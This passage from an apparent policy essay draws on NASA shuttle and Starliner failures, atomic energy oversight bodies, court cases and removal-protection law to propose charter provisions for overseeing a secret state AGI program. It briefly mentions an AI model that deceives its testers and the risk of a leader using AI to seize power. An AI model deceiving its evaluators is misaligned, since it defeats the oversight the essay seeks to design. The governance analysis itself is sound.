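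The designers expected no hot gas to reach the shuttle's O-rings. When gas damaged one on the second flight, in 1981, the engineers studied it, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and judged the risk acceptable. The shuttle came home safely, which seemed to confirm the calculation. The next damaged ring was then within their experience, so it needed less explanation. When the damage got worse, they compared it with the last flight instead of the original design.

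A flight in April 1985 should have interrupted this, because a ring in the nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches when Marshall had predicted a loss of at most 0.070. Mulloy's office imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row without telling senior managers. By then managers at NASA and Thiokol were treating the faulty joint as "an acceptable flight risk", in the words of the Rogers Commission.

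Boisjoly had taken part in this too. The chart he showed on the last night included his reasons for thinking it safe to keep flying in warmer weather. Vaughan's account doesn't excuse Reinartz, who could have made a phone call. But if she is right, careful people in the same jobs would have inherited the same assumptions, so replacing the managers would not have been enough. The program needed someone who had not agreed to the earlier flights.

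### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint, created a new safety office at headquarters and flew again after 32 months. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and hit its left wing 82 seconds after launch. Foam had come off on at least 65 of the 79 earlier flights for which NASA had good photographs. The original design rules allowed no debris to hit the shuttle, but by 2003 most managers considered foam a maintenance problem.

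The engineers assessing the strike wanted pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests, none of which succeeded. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked who required the pictures, found no one who formally did, and ended the inquiry to the Defense Department. The engineers could not show that they needed the pictures without first having them. One of them, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it.

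Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing seven more astronauts. The board later fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across. It also found that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if NASA had known about the damage early in the flight, though the attempt would have been very risky.

As in 1986, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The safety staff attended the meetings this time but said little, and their funding came from the shuttle program they were checking. The board therefore proposed an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive a technical requirement, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. If such a body had existed in 1985, Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint.

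### The odds of losing a shuttle

While investigating the Challenger accident, Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle flight was to end in disaster. The answers he reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* ranged from about 1 in 100 (working engineers) to 1 in 100,000 (management). He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

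The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, which is enough to compare the two estimates:

| Estimated risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 135 ÷ 100,000 = 0.00135 | About 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 135 ÷ 100 = 1.35 | About 39% |

NASA lost two shuttles. The calculation oversimplifies by assuming that every flight was equally dangerous. A study NASA completed in 2011 put the risk on the flights before Challenger at roughly one in ten. By that measure, the engineers' estimate of roughly one in 100 was too low by a factor of ten. The managers, who had the power to stop a launch, estimated roughly one in 100,000, which was too low by a factor of ten thousand.

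### What NASA changed

NASA adopted a modified version of the board's proposal. Since 2006 it has had technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, with budgets separate from the programs they check. An engineer who disagrees with a decision can formally appeal it, if necessary as far as the administrator. The technical authorities still work for NASA, and the administrator can overrule them.

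In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and decided to fly. The two officials did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, though Griffin may have been lucky. But he knew what his experts thought and took public responsibility for overruling them, and no one had done both before Challenger's launch.

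The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo fire, is further removed from NASA. In 1986 its legal duty was to advise the administrator, and there was no sign that it had ever examined the booster joints. In 2002 its chairman told Congress that he had never been so worried about the shuttle. All nine members resigned in September 2003 after critics called the panel ineffective, and Congress strengthened its duties two years later. The US Code's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* (2019) requires the panel to report every year to Congress as well as to the administrator, and to advise them on NASA's management and culture. The administrator still appoints the members, up to four of whom may be NASA employees.

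The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel cannot stop a launch or make NASA accept its advice. It can watch NASA make decisions, question employees and contractors, and hold public meetings every quarter, according to its *Annual Report for 2024* (2025). Its advice sometimes has an effect. In February 2026 the panel called on NASA to rethink Artemis III, a planned Moon landing, because it depended on too many untried steps. Within days the administrator, Jared Isaacman, changed the mission to a test in Earth orbit, though he said that NASA had already begun revising its plans.

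### Starliner

The new arrangements faced a hard test in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first flight with a crew, carrying two astronauts to the space station. Thrusters had failed on both earlier flights, which had no crew, and NASA had accepted the risk without finding the cause. This time, five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and for a while it could not move forward. The crew and controllers got four of them working again and docked. NASA then spent the summer arguing about whether to bring the astronauts home in the capsule.

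An independent team interviewed 66 people for a report that NASA released in February 2026. The team found three root causes. The most damaging to safety accountability was NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry crews, which made NASA more willing to accept risk from Boeing. The other two were NASA's hands-off management of the contract and Boeing's poor engineering of the propulsion system.

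Leaders of the program and of Boeing seemed determined from the start to fly the crew home in Starliner. Roberto's *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026) quotes one person who told the investigators, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction." Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that others described shouting in meetings, and colleagues who berated safety engineers while their microphones were on mute. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, some felt that they had to prove the spacecraft unsafe. It was the third time in 38 years that NASA engineers or contractors had been in that position.

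This time the objectors won. The technical authorities felt that the program was ignoring them, but they had a formal channel that bypassed it, and senior officials ordered more analysis before deciding. Starliner came back without its crew in September. Another thruster failed during the descent, leaving no backup on that axis, and one more failure there would have killed anyone aboard. The two astronauts returned safely the following March in a SpaceX capsule. Having another way to bring them home made it much easier for NASA to listen, though Challenger's engineers had an even easier alternative in waiting for a warmer day.

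As with Mulloy's waivers, the program's leaders decided for themselves how serious their problem was, and they avoided declaring a mishap, which would have brought in outsiders. NASA must order an independent investigation of any "Type A" mishap, a category that starts at $2 million of damage. Starliner's losses were more than a hundred times that, but NASA did not declare a mishap for 20 months. Isaacman blamed concern for the program's reputation. He took office after the flight, so he could criticize those decisions more easily than the people who made them could. But the safety panel had already complained that the missing declaration confused everyone about who was in charge, and SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* quotes the panel's criticism of NASA's "failure to declare a mishap".

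### What AI researchers can do now

AI researchers have often objected by resigning. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned the next month over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, saying OpenAI had rushed to announce it before defining the guardrails. The public learns from such resignations that someone inside is worried, but rarely learns of a specific hazard, because the person still has a duty of confidentiality. The company also loses one of the people most likely to object next time.

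Resigning would accomplish even less in a secret state program. Sharma and Kalinowski could publish their reasons and look for work at another company. Someone who left the country's only AGI project might have nowhere else to do the same work, and could go to prison for explaining why they left.

The new whistleblower rules help mainly by protecting experts from retaliation. Since January 2026, California has forbidden developers of the most advanced models to punish safety staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe to their managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, give whoever made the report monthly updates and brief their directors on reports every quarter. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer who comes across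 a hazard during other work may have to rely on older, more general laws. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers across the country, including contractors. In August 2026, the European Union extended its whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of its AI Act, but the Act does not cover AI built only for military or national security purposes.

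Government employees have their own protections, but these are weakest against the loss of a security clearance, which is what happened to Oppenheimer. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the board that hears federal workers' appeals may not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. The law bars officials from using clearances to punish whistleblowers, but appeals stay mostly within the executive branch, under a president who might want the program to move quickly.

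Better protection would have helped Oppenheimer, Gofman and Tamplin, but it would not have saved Challenger, because Boisjoly was free to object and did. He had only one evening before the launch, and investigating his complaint would have taken months. He needed a rule that sent his objection to the launch director and made the company prove that the seals would work.

There is a case against giving every objector a veto. Gofman and Tamplin probably overstated their numbers, and a large program will always have someone who thinks the next step is a mistake. An objection should therefore delay a step only until someone independent has ruled on it. The safety authority proposed earlier could do this, and its staff could attend the program's meetings without depending on the program for their pay. The deadlines below are a matter of judgment:

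> The program must show that each step is safe, and an objector need not prove that it is dangerous. Any employee, contractor or adviser may object in writing, and the program must send the objection, unedited, to the Safety Authority and to the official who makes the final decision. The step may not go ahead until the Authority has ruled on the objection, which it must do within seven days unless it needs new tests. The Authority must employ the program's safety staff, and only the Authority may waive a safety limit or decide that an incident is not serious. It must report any second waiver of the same limit to the legislature's oversight committee. Anyone may take secret information about a hazard to the Authority or the committee. Nobody may lose a job, pay, staff, research funds, computing time or a security clearance for an honest objection. If the program takes any of these from an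 objector within three years of the objection, it must prove to a court with access to the secret evidence that it had another reason.

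## Who can check a secret program from outside

An engineer who reports a hazard to a regulator or a legislative committee needs someone there who can read the secrets, wants to act on them, and won't lose office for doing so. Legislators, auditors, expert boards, independent commissioners and judges have all checked atomic energy programs from outside. Each check worked at times, but each had a weakness that a president, a department or the overseers themselves eventually exposed.

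### The Joint Committee

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had more power over a secret program than any other group of American legislators has had. Its members and cleared staff could see Restricted Data. The 1954 Act required agreements to share nuclear technology with other countries to be submitted to the committee at least 30 days before they took effect. From 1958, the two houses of Congress could block an agreement to share weapons information by passing a resolution that the president could not veto. The committee also authorized construction projects in advance, and from 1963 it authorized the US AEC's whole budget.

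In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green, a former US AEC lawyer, and the political scientist Alan Rosenthal called the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "probably the most powerful Congressional committee in the history of the nation". They wrote that it helped make decisions as well as review them.

The committee could use that power well. In late 1960, a group of its members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. At one base, Agnew saw a lone American sentry guarding allied aircraft loaded with American atomic bombs. The sentry could not have stopped the pilots from taking off. The committee reported this to President Kennedy's new administration, and in June 1962 Kennedy ordered electronic locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe. The legislators had the clearance to visit the base, an expert who understood what he saw there, and access to a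 president who could order a change. At the time, the public had no other way to learn of the danger.

The committee also held long public hearings on fallout in 1957 and 1959, which released much more information than the US AEC had volunteered.

Green and Rosenthal's main charge was that the committee had become the program's chief advocate. It often attacked the US AEC, but usually for moving too slowly. Senator McMahon, its chairman in 1949, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1956, members sponsored a bill to make the US AEC build large power reactors itself, but the House defeated it. The committee also helped prolong a nuclear-powered bomber project that cost about $1 billion over 15 years and never achieved nuclear-powered flight before Kennedy cancelled it in 1961.

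William Borden set off the case against Oppenheimer in November 1953, a few months after leaving his post as the committee's staff director, by writing to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. An engineer with doubts about the program would have had reason to hesitate before confiding in the committee's staff.

Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had political reasons to support the program. Clinton Anderson represented New Mexico, which had Los Alamos; Henry Jackson represented Washington, which had Hanford; and Albert Gore Sr. represented Tennessee, which had Oak Ridge. Secrecy made this worse because few other legislators knew enough to challenge the committee. No other committee handled atomic bills, either. Congress had given the committee the same conflict of interest it had given the US AEC.

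That conflict helps explain why the right to be "fully and currently informed" achieved less than its wording suggested, since such a right does little when the overseer would rather not have the information. The US AEC withheld the experts' letter about the Fermi reactor in 1956 and the new Brookhaven casualty figures in 1965. Anderson fought over the letter, but in 1965 the committee was about to renew the industry's accident insurance and did not insist on seeing the figures.

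By the mid-1970s, the committee's strongest leaders were retiring and public opinion had turned against nuclear power. In January 1977 the House took away the committee's power over bills, and later that year Congress abolished it and divided its work among several committees.

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 suggested a joint committee on intelligence modeled on the former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, because oversight was split among too many committees. It also wanted to end the eight-year limit on serving on the intelligence committees, so that members could build up expertise. The Joint Committee's record is a reason to keep the limit, since its members had plenty of expertise but too little distance from the program they oversaw. A permanent technical staff could preserve the knowledge while the legislators rotated.

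### Parliament and the auditor in India

India's Parliament has never had a committee with comparable access to atomic secrets. Parliament learned of the country's first nuclear test, in May 1974, after the explosion. Since 1993 a standing committee has examined the atomic and space departments' budgets, but its recommendations do not bind the government.

The Public Accounts Committee is more independent. None of its 22 members is a minister, and by custom an opposition member has chaired it since 1967. It works mostly from the reports of the Comptroller and Auditor General, who is better protected from dismissal than any American commissioner ever was. India's constitution allows his removal only by the procedure used for a Supreme Court judge, which requires a two-thirds vote in both houses of Parliament.

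The auditor's best-known work on the space program examined a January 2005 contract between Antrix, ISRO's commercial arm, and Devas Multimedia, a new company whose founders included former ISRO officials. Antrix agreed to lease Devas most of the capacity of two planned satellites. The chairman of the Space Commission also ran ISRO and the Department of Space and chaired Antrix. Later that year, the department asked the cabinet to pay for the first satellite without mentioning that Antrix had already promised most of the capacity to Devas.

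An internal review began in 2009, and the Space Commission recommended cancelling the contract in July 2010. The government cancelled it in February 2011, after newspapers reported that the auditor was examining the contract. The auditor's full report followed in 2012. Separating the four posts might have exposed the problem in 2005, because someone in the cabinet or the commission who had not negotiated the contract would have had to approve it.

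Auditors examine what a department has already done, so they find problems late. They also focus on spending, so they would probably find an improper contract more easily than a model that deceives its testers. They cannot compel anyone to act. In 2013, India's Public Accounts Committee took up the auditor's findings on the country's nuclear regulator and criticized the regulator's lack of legal independence, but Parliament did not give the regulator a statutory basis for another twelve years.

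### The nuclear safety board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is the closest existing model for overseeing a secret AGI program, because it works inside secret weapons plants. Congress created it in 1988, after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had made legislators doubt that the Energy Department could judge its own reactors and plutonium plants. By law, the energy secretary is still both "operator and regulator" of those sites, as a department official notes in Sosson (2026), *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*.

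*Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the board operates. The board has about 110 staff to cover roughly 100 facilities at ten sites. Inspectors live near five of the sites and write weekly reports, which the board publishes. The board's formal recommendations do not bind the Department of Energy, but the board must publish them and the energy secretary must answer in writing.

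The board's recommendations can be enough to make a plant safer. In 2009 it warned that a fire after an earthquake at Los Alamos's plutonium building could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose. The secretary accepted the recommendation, and the laboratory strengthened the building and reduced the amount of material that could burn. In more routine work, the board also questioned the design of a new plutonium plant at Savannah River, in South Carolina. According to GAO, the designers had assumed that workers would see or smell a spill or fire and leave before they received any radiation. The board pointed out that the department's other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption.

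The secretary can also reject a recommendation, as happened in 2019 with one about tritium at Savannah River. But threats to the board's access and membership have been more serious.

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which narrowed what the board could see. The order defined the public as people outside a site's boundary, which implied that the board was not responsible for the safety of workers inside. It also excluded many facilities the department considered less hazardous and let officials withhold drafts and other documents that preceded a decision. The department argued that it was clarifying who spoke for it and that contractors should not make commitments on its behalf. It could have done this reasonably without excluding workers' safety from the board's oversight.

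The board held public hearings, and in December 2019 Congress strengthened the board's legal right to "prompt and unfettered access". The department revised the order in 2020, and the two agencies signed a memorandum on access in 2022. By then the board had regained most of what it had lost, because the dispute was public and Congress took an interest.

The board then lost too many members to keep a quorum, which requires three. GAO found that its five seats had not all been filled since 2017. That year its chairman, Sean Sullivan, privately proposed to the White House that the board be abolished. It lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024 and lost it again in January 2025. The acting chairman's term ended in October 2025, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Her term ends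 in October 2027.

Presidents of both parties let this happen, and one of Congress's reforms made it easier. Members used to stay on after their terms expired until someone replaced them. In 2018 outside reviewers blamed quarrels among the members for poor morale, so Congress barred members from staying on unless the board needed them to keep a quorum. That exception could not restore a quorum once it was lost. A new member's five-year term also counts from the date the previous term expired, even if the seat has been empty since then, so Lee lost nearly two years of hers while waiting for the president and Senate to act.

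Without a quorum, the board cannot issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. After a year without one, a point it reached in January 2026, it can do little more than advise. Its staff still inspect sites, and in October 2025 they sent the department a report on the Los Alamos plutonium building (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). Department officials told GAO that the vacancies did not affect their daily dealings with the board.

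The dispute over access has since returned. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026), an article about the nuclear site in Nevada, reports that the board's chair wrote to Congress in the summer of 2026 to complain of being refused unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases. *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (nuclear-news, 2026), a campaigners' appeal, adds that the restrictions affected resident inspectors at Los Alamos, which is increasing its production of plutonium bomb cores. The campaigners want less of that production, so the chair's letter is better evidence. Having a quorum and being able to hold public hearings helped the board win the argument in 2018, but in 2026 it had only one member and no power to hold a hearing.

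### The theory behind removal protection

A president can weaken a board by leaving seats empty or, more quickly, by dismissing its members. American law restricted such dismissals for most of the twentieth century.

The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president. The Supreme Court held in 1926 that this includes the power to dismiss officials who carry out the law, but it made an exception in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, because they disagreed about policy. Humphrey died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It reasoned that the commissioners filled in the details of Congress's laws and decided cases, so their work was partly legislative and partly judicial. It also reasoned that officials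 whom the president could fire at will could not be expected to stay independent of him.

Congress built dozens of commissions on this exception. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act protected the US AEC's commissioners from removal in the same words that had protected Humphrey. The theory never fitted the AEC well, since making atomic bombs is neither legislative nor judicial, but no court had to decide whether the protection was valid. The theory fitted the NRC much better, because the NRC writes rules and decides on licenses.

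The Supreme Court ended the exception on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In March 2025 President Trump had dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the Court ruled against her six to three, overruling what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties, and that the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises that power.

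Roberts defended this as a form of accountability, arguing that if the president controls every agency, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". The argument is strong for an agency whose actions people can see, but much weaker for a secret program, because voters cannot blame a president for a hazard they have never heard of. It also offers little comfort to anyone who, like Davidson and colleagues, fears that a leader might use AI to seize power.

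Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, listed the NRC among the agencies that would probably lose their independence. She also pointed out that removal protection had supported other safeguards. A president who can fire commissioners at will can get around a limit on how many members come from one party by firing the other party's members, and can end any fixed term early. The law sets a similar limit for the postal service's board, allowing no more than five governors from one party, but by July the administration had nominated only Republicans, according to Heckman and Wagner (2026), in *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards*.

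### What happened to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

In June 2025, before the ruling, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whom he had appointed in 2020 and whose term ran to 2029. Hanson was the first NRC commissioner any president had fired, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The dismissal email gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman said that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

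The direction came from an executive order Trump had signed the month before, which required the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its rules. According to a letter of 18 September 2026, posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the revision includes 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. For example, the NRC has proposed to drop the requirement that companies keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and to rely on fixed thresholds instead. The letter asks whether anyone at the NRC has examined the combined effect of the changes, and requests the formal dissents NRC staff have filed.

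In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the body that warned about the Fermi reactor in 1956. The committee will now focus on new designs and important safety questions, partly so the NRC can meet the order's licensing deadlines, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change.

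Some of these reforms may be sensible. The NRC had a reputation for slowness long before 2025, and nobody has shown that the revision has made a reactor less safe. The commission returned to five members in January 2026, three Republicans and two Democrats (Morgan Lewis (2026), *With a new chair and full commission NRC enters 2026*). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in June that "independence does not mean isolation" and that the demand for power requires regulators to act faster (Acharya (2026), *'Independence does not mean isolation'*).

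But the commissioners all know that Hanson was fired, and since *Slaughter* a lawsuit is unlikely to save the next commissioner's job. They would be deciding whether to refuse a reactor that the president wanted, while a regulator for a state AGI program would have to refuse the president's own project.

### Can Congress still insulate a commission?

The law almost certainly cannot protect members of a body that grants licenses or orders shutdowns from being fired by the president, because the Supreme Court now places those powers under the president. Some lawyers are more cautious. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, quote Ari Peskoe of Harvard, who noted that the ruling does not expressly strike down the protection of energy commissioners. Someone would have to be fired and sue before a court could settle the question. Such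 a lawsuit seems unlikely to succeed for an official who could halt a national security program.

The justices left some exceptions open, including one for the Federal Reserve, which they treated as the heir to the early national banks. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that they separately ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in office while her case continued. An AI regulator could not claim a similar historical exception, because it has no eighteenth-century predecessor.

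The other exception is more useful. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and he distinguished enforcing the law from gathering information for legislators. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, already holds such a position. He serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. But in 1986 the Court held that he may not exercise executive power because Congress can remove him. An American overseer can therefore be protected from the president or have the power to stop the program, but probably not both.

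Even a protected investigator can be refused access. In 2002 the Comptroller General sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of meetings about energy policy, and a judge dismissed the case. Congress also can't go back to giving a committee a veto, because the Supreme Court struck down vetoes of that kind in 1983.

Congress can, however, decide what happens when an overseer is missing. When the nuclear safety board lost its members, it also lost its powers, while the weapons plants kept operating. A statute could instead forbid any large training run without a license, require Senate-confirmed board members to vote for that license, and let no one else grant it if their seats were empty. A president could still fire the whole board, but could not lawfully train the next model until the Senate confirmed replacements. The statute could also suspend the license whenever an investigator was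 shut out.

Congress could also make the program's authority expire every year unless a new law renewed it. It could then end that authority by declining to pass a bill, without needing a committee veto.

Under these rules, a Senate majority could halt the program for reasons unrelated to safety, perhaps while China was catching up, and a compliant majority could confirm a president's loyalists within days. A president might also claim that his power as commander in chief let him ignore the statute. No charter can rule that out, but a clear prohibition would at least give contractors and engineers a legal reason to refuse. The present arrangement requires much less of a president. The Super Intelligence Force, for example, reports to him and his chief of staff, so it is not an outside check.

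Other countries have more freedom to protect overseers from the government. India's constitution already protects an auditor this way, and Parliament could pass an ordinary law giving a safety regulator similar protection.

### Courts and the fallout victims

American judges can order the government to pay or to stop, and a president cannot fire them. But they have given very little to the people harmed by atomic secrecy.

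In 1979 nearly 1,200 people sued in *Allen v. United States* over cancers and deaths they blamed on fallout from the Nevada tests. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the claims as examples, and in 1984 he found for the plaintiffs in ten. He ruled that the government had been negligent because it had not adequately measured the fallout, warned people about it or told them how to reduce their exposure.

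A federal appeals court reversed him in 1987, without finding that the US AEC had been careful. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the government for negligence, but it exempts any "discretionary function", meaning a policy choice, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". The court held that deciding how much to warn the public was such a choice, because officials had to weigh safety against the needs of the tests and the risk of causing alarm. One judge agreed with the result but remarked that many people would be surprised that the king could still do no wrong. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 1988.

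Without the rule, judges could second-guess almost any decision about defense or public spending. But it gave the US AEC the most protection for its worst conduct, because reassuring people instead of warning them was a deliberate policy.

Secrecy also distorts the evidence. Ranchers who lost about 4,400 sheep after the 1953 tests sued and lost in 1956, when the government's experts blamed other causes. In 1982 the judge in that case, Sherman Christensen, concluded from newly released documents that the government had deceived him, and ordered a new trial. An appeals court overturned the order.

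Judges have sometimes accepted secrecy claims without looking at the evidence. After an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilian engineers asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the report contained military secrets, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the claim without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and an engine fire and contained almost nothing about secret equipment. The government still relies on the ruling, *United States v. Reynolds*, to withhold secrets from courts.

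Suing a contractor might not help. In 1984 Congress made the government the only defendant in lawsuits over contractors' work on atomic tests, and the government was protected by the immunity that defeated the fallout victims' lawsuits. A state AGI program could ask for the same arrangement for its companies.

Congress provided compensation through the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of October 1990, which included an apology and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties downwind of the tests and developed certain cancers. They did not have to prove that fallout had caused the disease. Uranium miners could receive $100,000. The program paid out more than $2.5 billion before it lapsed in June 2024, and Congress revived it in July 2025 with larger payments and more eligible areas. It helped many families, but it began almost 40 years after the first Nevada test and did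 not force anyone to change a dangerous practice.

Courts have done better when a statute set a specific duty. In 1984 a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the Oak Ridge weapons plant had to obey the federal hazardous waste law, rejecting the Energy Department's argument that atomic law exempted the plant. Because Congress had already written the rule, the judge did not need to weigh national security against safety.

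### Would state AI laws bind a federal program?

The state AI laws of 2026 would not bind a federal agency that built AGI itself. Since 1819 the Supreme Court has held that states may not control the federal government's operations, and in 1976 it ruled that a federal site needs no state permit unless Congress clearly requires one. California's frontier AI law applies to private developers, not federal agencies. In practice, the same is true of New York's RAISE Act, which will require companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

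A state can usually apply a general law to a federal contractor, as long as the law does not single out federal work or obstruct it. In 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for sick cleanup workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation, because the law applied only to federal contractors. A company building AGI for the federal government might therefore still owe California reports about its commercial models. But California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and classification rules would prevent the company from reporting much about the secret work.

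Congress can give states more power over federal sites, as it did in 1992 when it allowed them to fine those that broke hazardous-waste rules. In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico because workers had packed it with the wrong kind of cat litter. New Mexico proposed $54 million in penalties, and the Energy Department eventually agreed to spend more than $70 million on roads and other projects in the state. New Mexico had its own inspectors, and its governor did not work for the president. Few states have people who could inspect a frontier AI model, but a similar law could at least let them enforce deadlines for reporting incidents.

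### A provision for outside checks

An AGI charter should not depend on one overseer, since a president can dismiss a regulator, a department can exclude an investigator and a legislative committee can fall in love with the program. It should stop the program by default when any of them is missing. The oversight committee should also be separate from the legislators who fund the work. The periods below are a matter of judgment, and a country whose constitution allows it should add removal protection for the Safety Authority's members:

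> The Safety Authority may grant a license only by a majority of all its seats, and only members the legislature has confirmed may vote. Nobody may act in place of a missing member. If the head of government dismisses a member, the Authority may grant no license for 90 days, and the dismissed member may give secret evidence to the oversight committee. The program's power to train models ends each year unless the legislature renews it by law. The oversight committee shall have its own cleared technical staff and no part in funding or promoting the program. No legislator may serve on it for more than eight years or while representing a place where the program has a major site. The legislature shall appoint an Inspector to enter any site, read any record, question anyone and report to the committee. The head of government may not dismiss the Inspector. If the program refuses the Inspector access,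 its licenses are suspended until it complies. Anyone the program injures may sue the government. The government may not argue that a failure to warn people, or to follow a safety rule, was a matter of discretion. A judge must read secret evidence before allowing the government to withhold it. State authorities may enforce the program's deadlines for reporting incidents that threaten their residents.

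## Which lessons carry over to AI

The charter provisions proposed so far come from experience with reactors, bombs and spacecraft. AI differs from all three, so a rule that worked for plutonium may have little effect on software.

Gibbons thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the nuclear comparison: who commands the technology, how its safety works, and what follows from calling AI development a Manhattan Project. She compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of AI companies, who can each decide to release a powerful model. She finds the comparison useful as a warning against leaving such decisions to one person, although a missile kills within half an hour and a model does its damage later, when people misuse it. She wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

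Her point about command applies even more strongly to a state program, which could give the president, who already controls the nuclear weapons, the decision about AGI too. That is a good reason to require several people to vote for any license.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The label is also misleading because the original ran in wartime, before Congress had created the US AEC, the Joint Committee or any reactor safety committee. A program that copied it would have almost no outside check.

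*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for policies that failed, or use the bold proposals of the 1940s to make equally bold ones for AI respectable, rather than treating nuclear institutions as a template. Hatz answers critics of the analogy by arguing that differences can be informative too. If a policy worked for uranium because of something AI lacks, designers learn not to copy it.

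The works closest in subject to a charter are about domestic safety rules. Several recommend a single outside overseer, and some recommend requiring developers to prove that risks stay below preset limits. Hatz calls these works quite optimistic. But they draw mainly on power stations, airliners, medicines and finance, where the government mostly regulates companies, so their optimism may not apply when a government regulates itself.

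A RAND study compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concludes that the best model depends on how AI develops:

- If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, nuclear governance is a useful guide.
- If the risks are small, governments could leave most of the rules to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet.
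- If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, the best guide may be genetic engineering, where scientists agreed in the 1970s to pause some experiments until they had safety guidelines.

A charter for a single state program is most useful if dangerous models stay expensive to build, because if they became cheap, the charter would bind only one of many builders.

The historian Adam Tooze distrusts historical analogies for AI. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people choose analogies with reassuring endings, such as a nuclear arms race that governments managed to contain. The atomic commissions' records are less reassuring, and they concern how a government controls its own experts. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, consider governing AI at home harder and more urgent than negotiating international frameworks.

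### Companies have the experts and the computers

In 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Companies also employed most of the US AEC's workforce, but the government owned the plants and the uranium. When General Electric took over Hanford from DuPont in 1946, the reactors stayed at the site. An AI company that left a state program could take its code and many of its researchers with it, so the government would be much less able to insist on safety.

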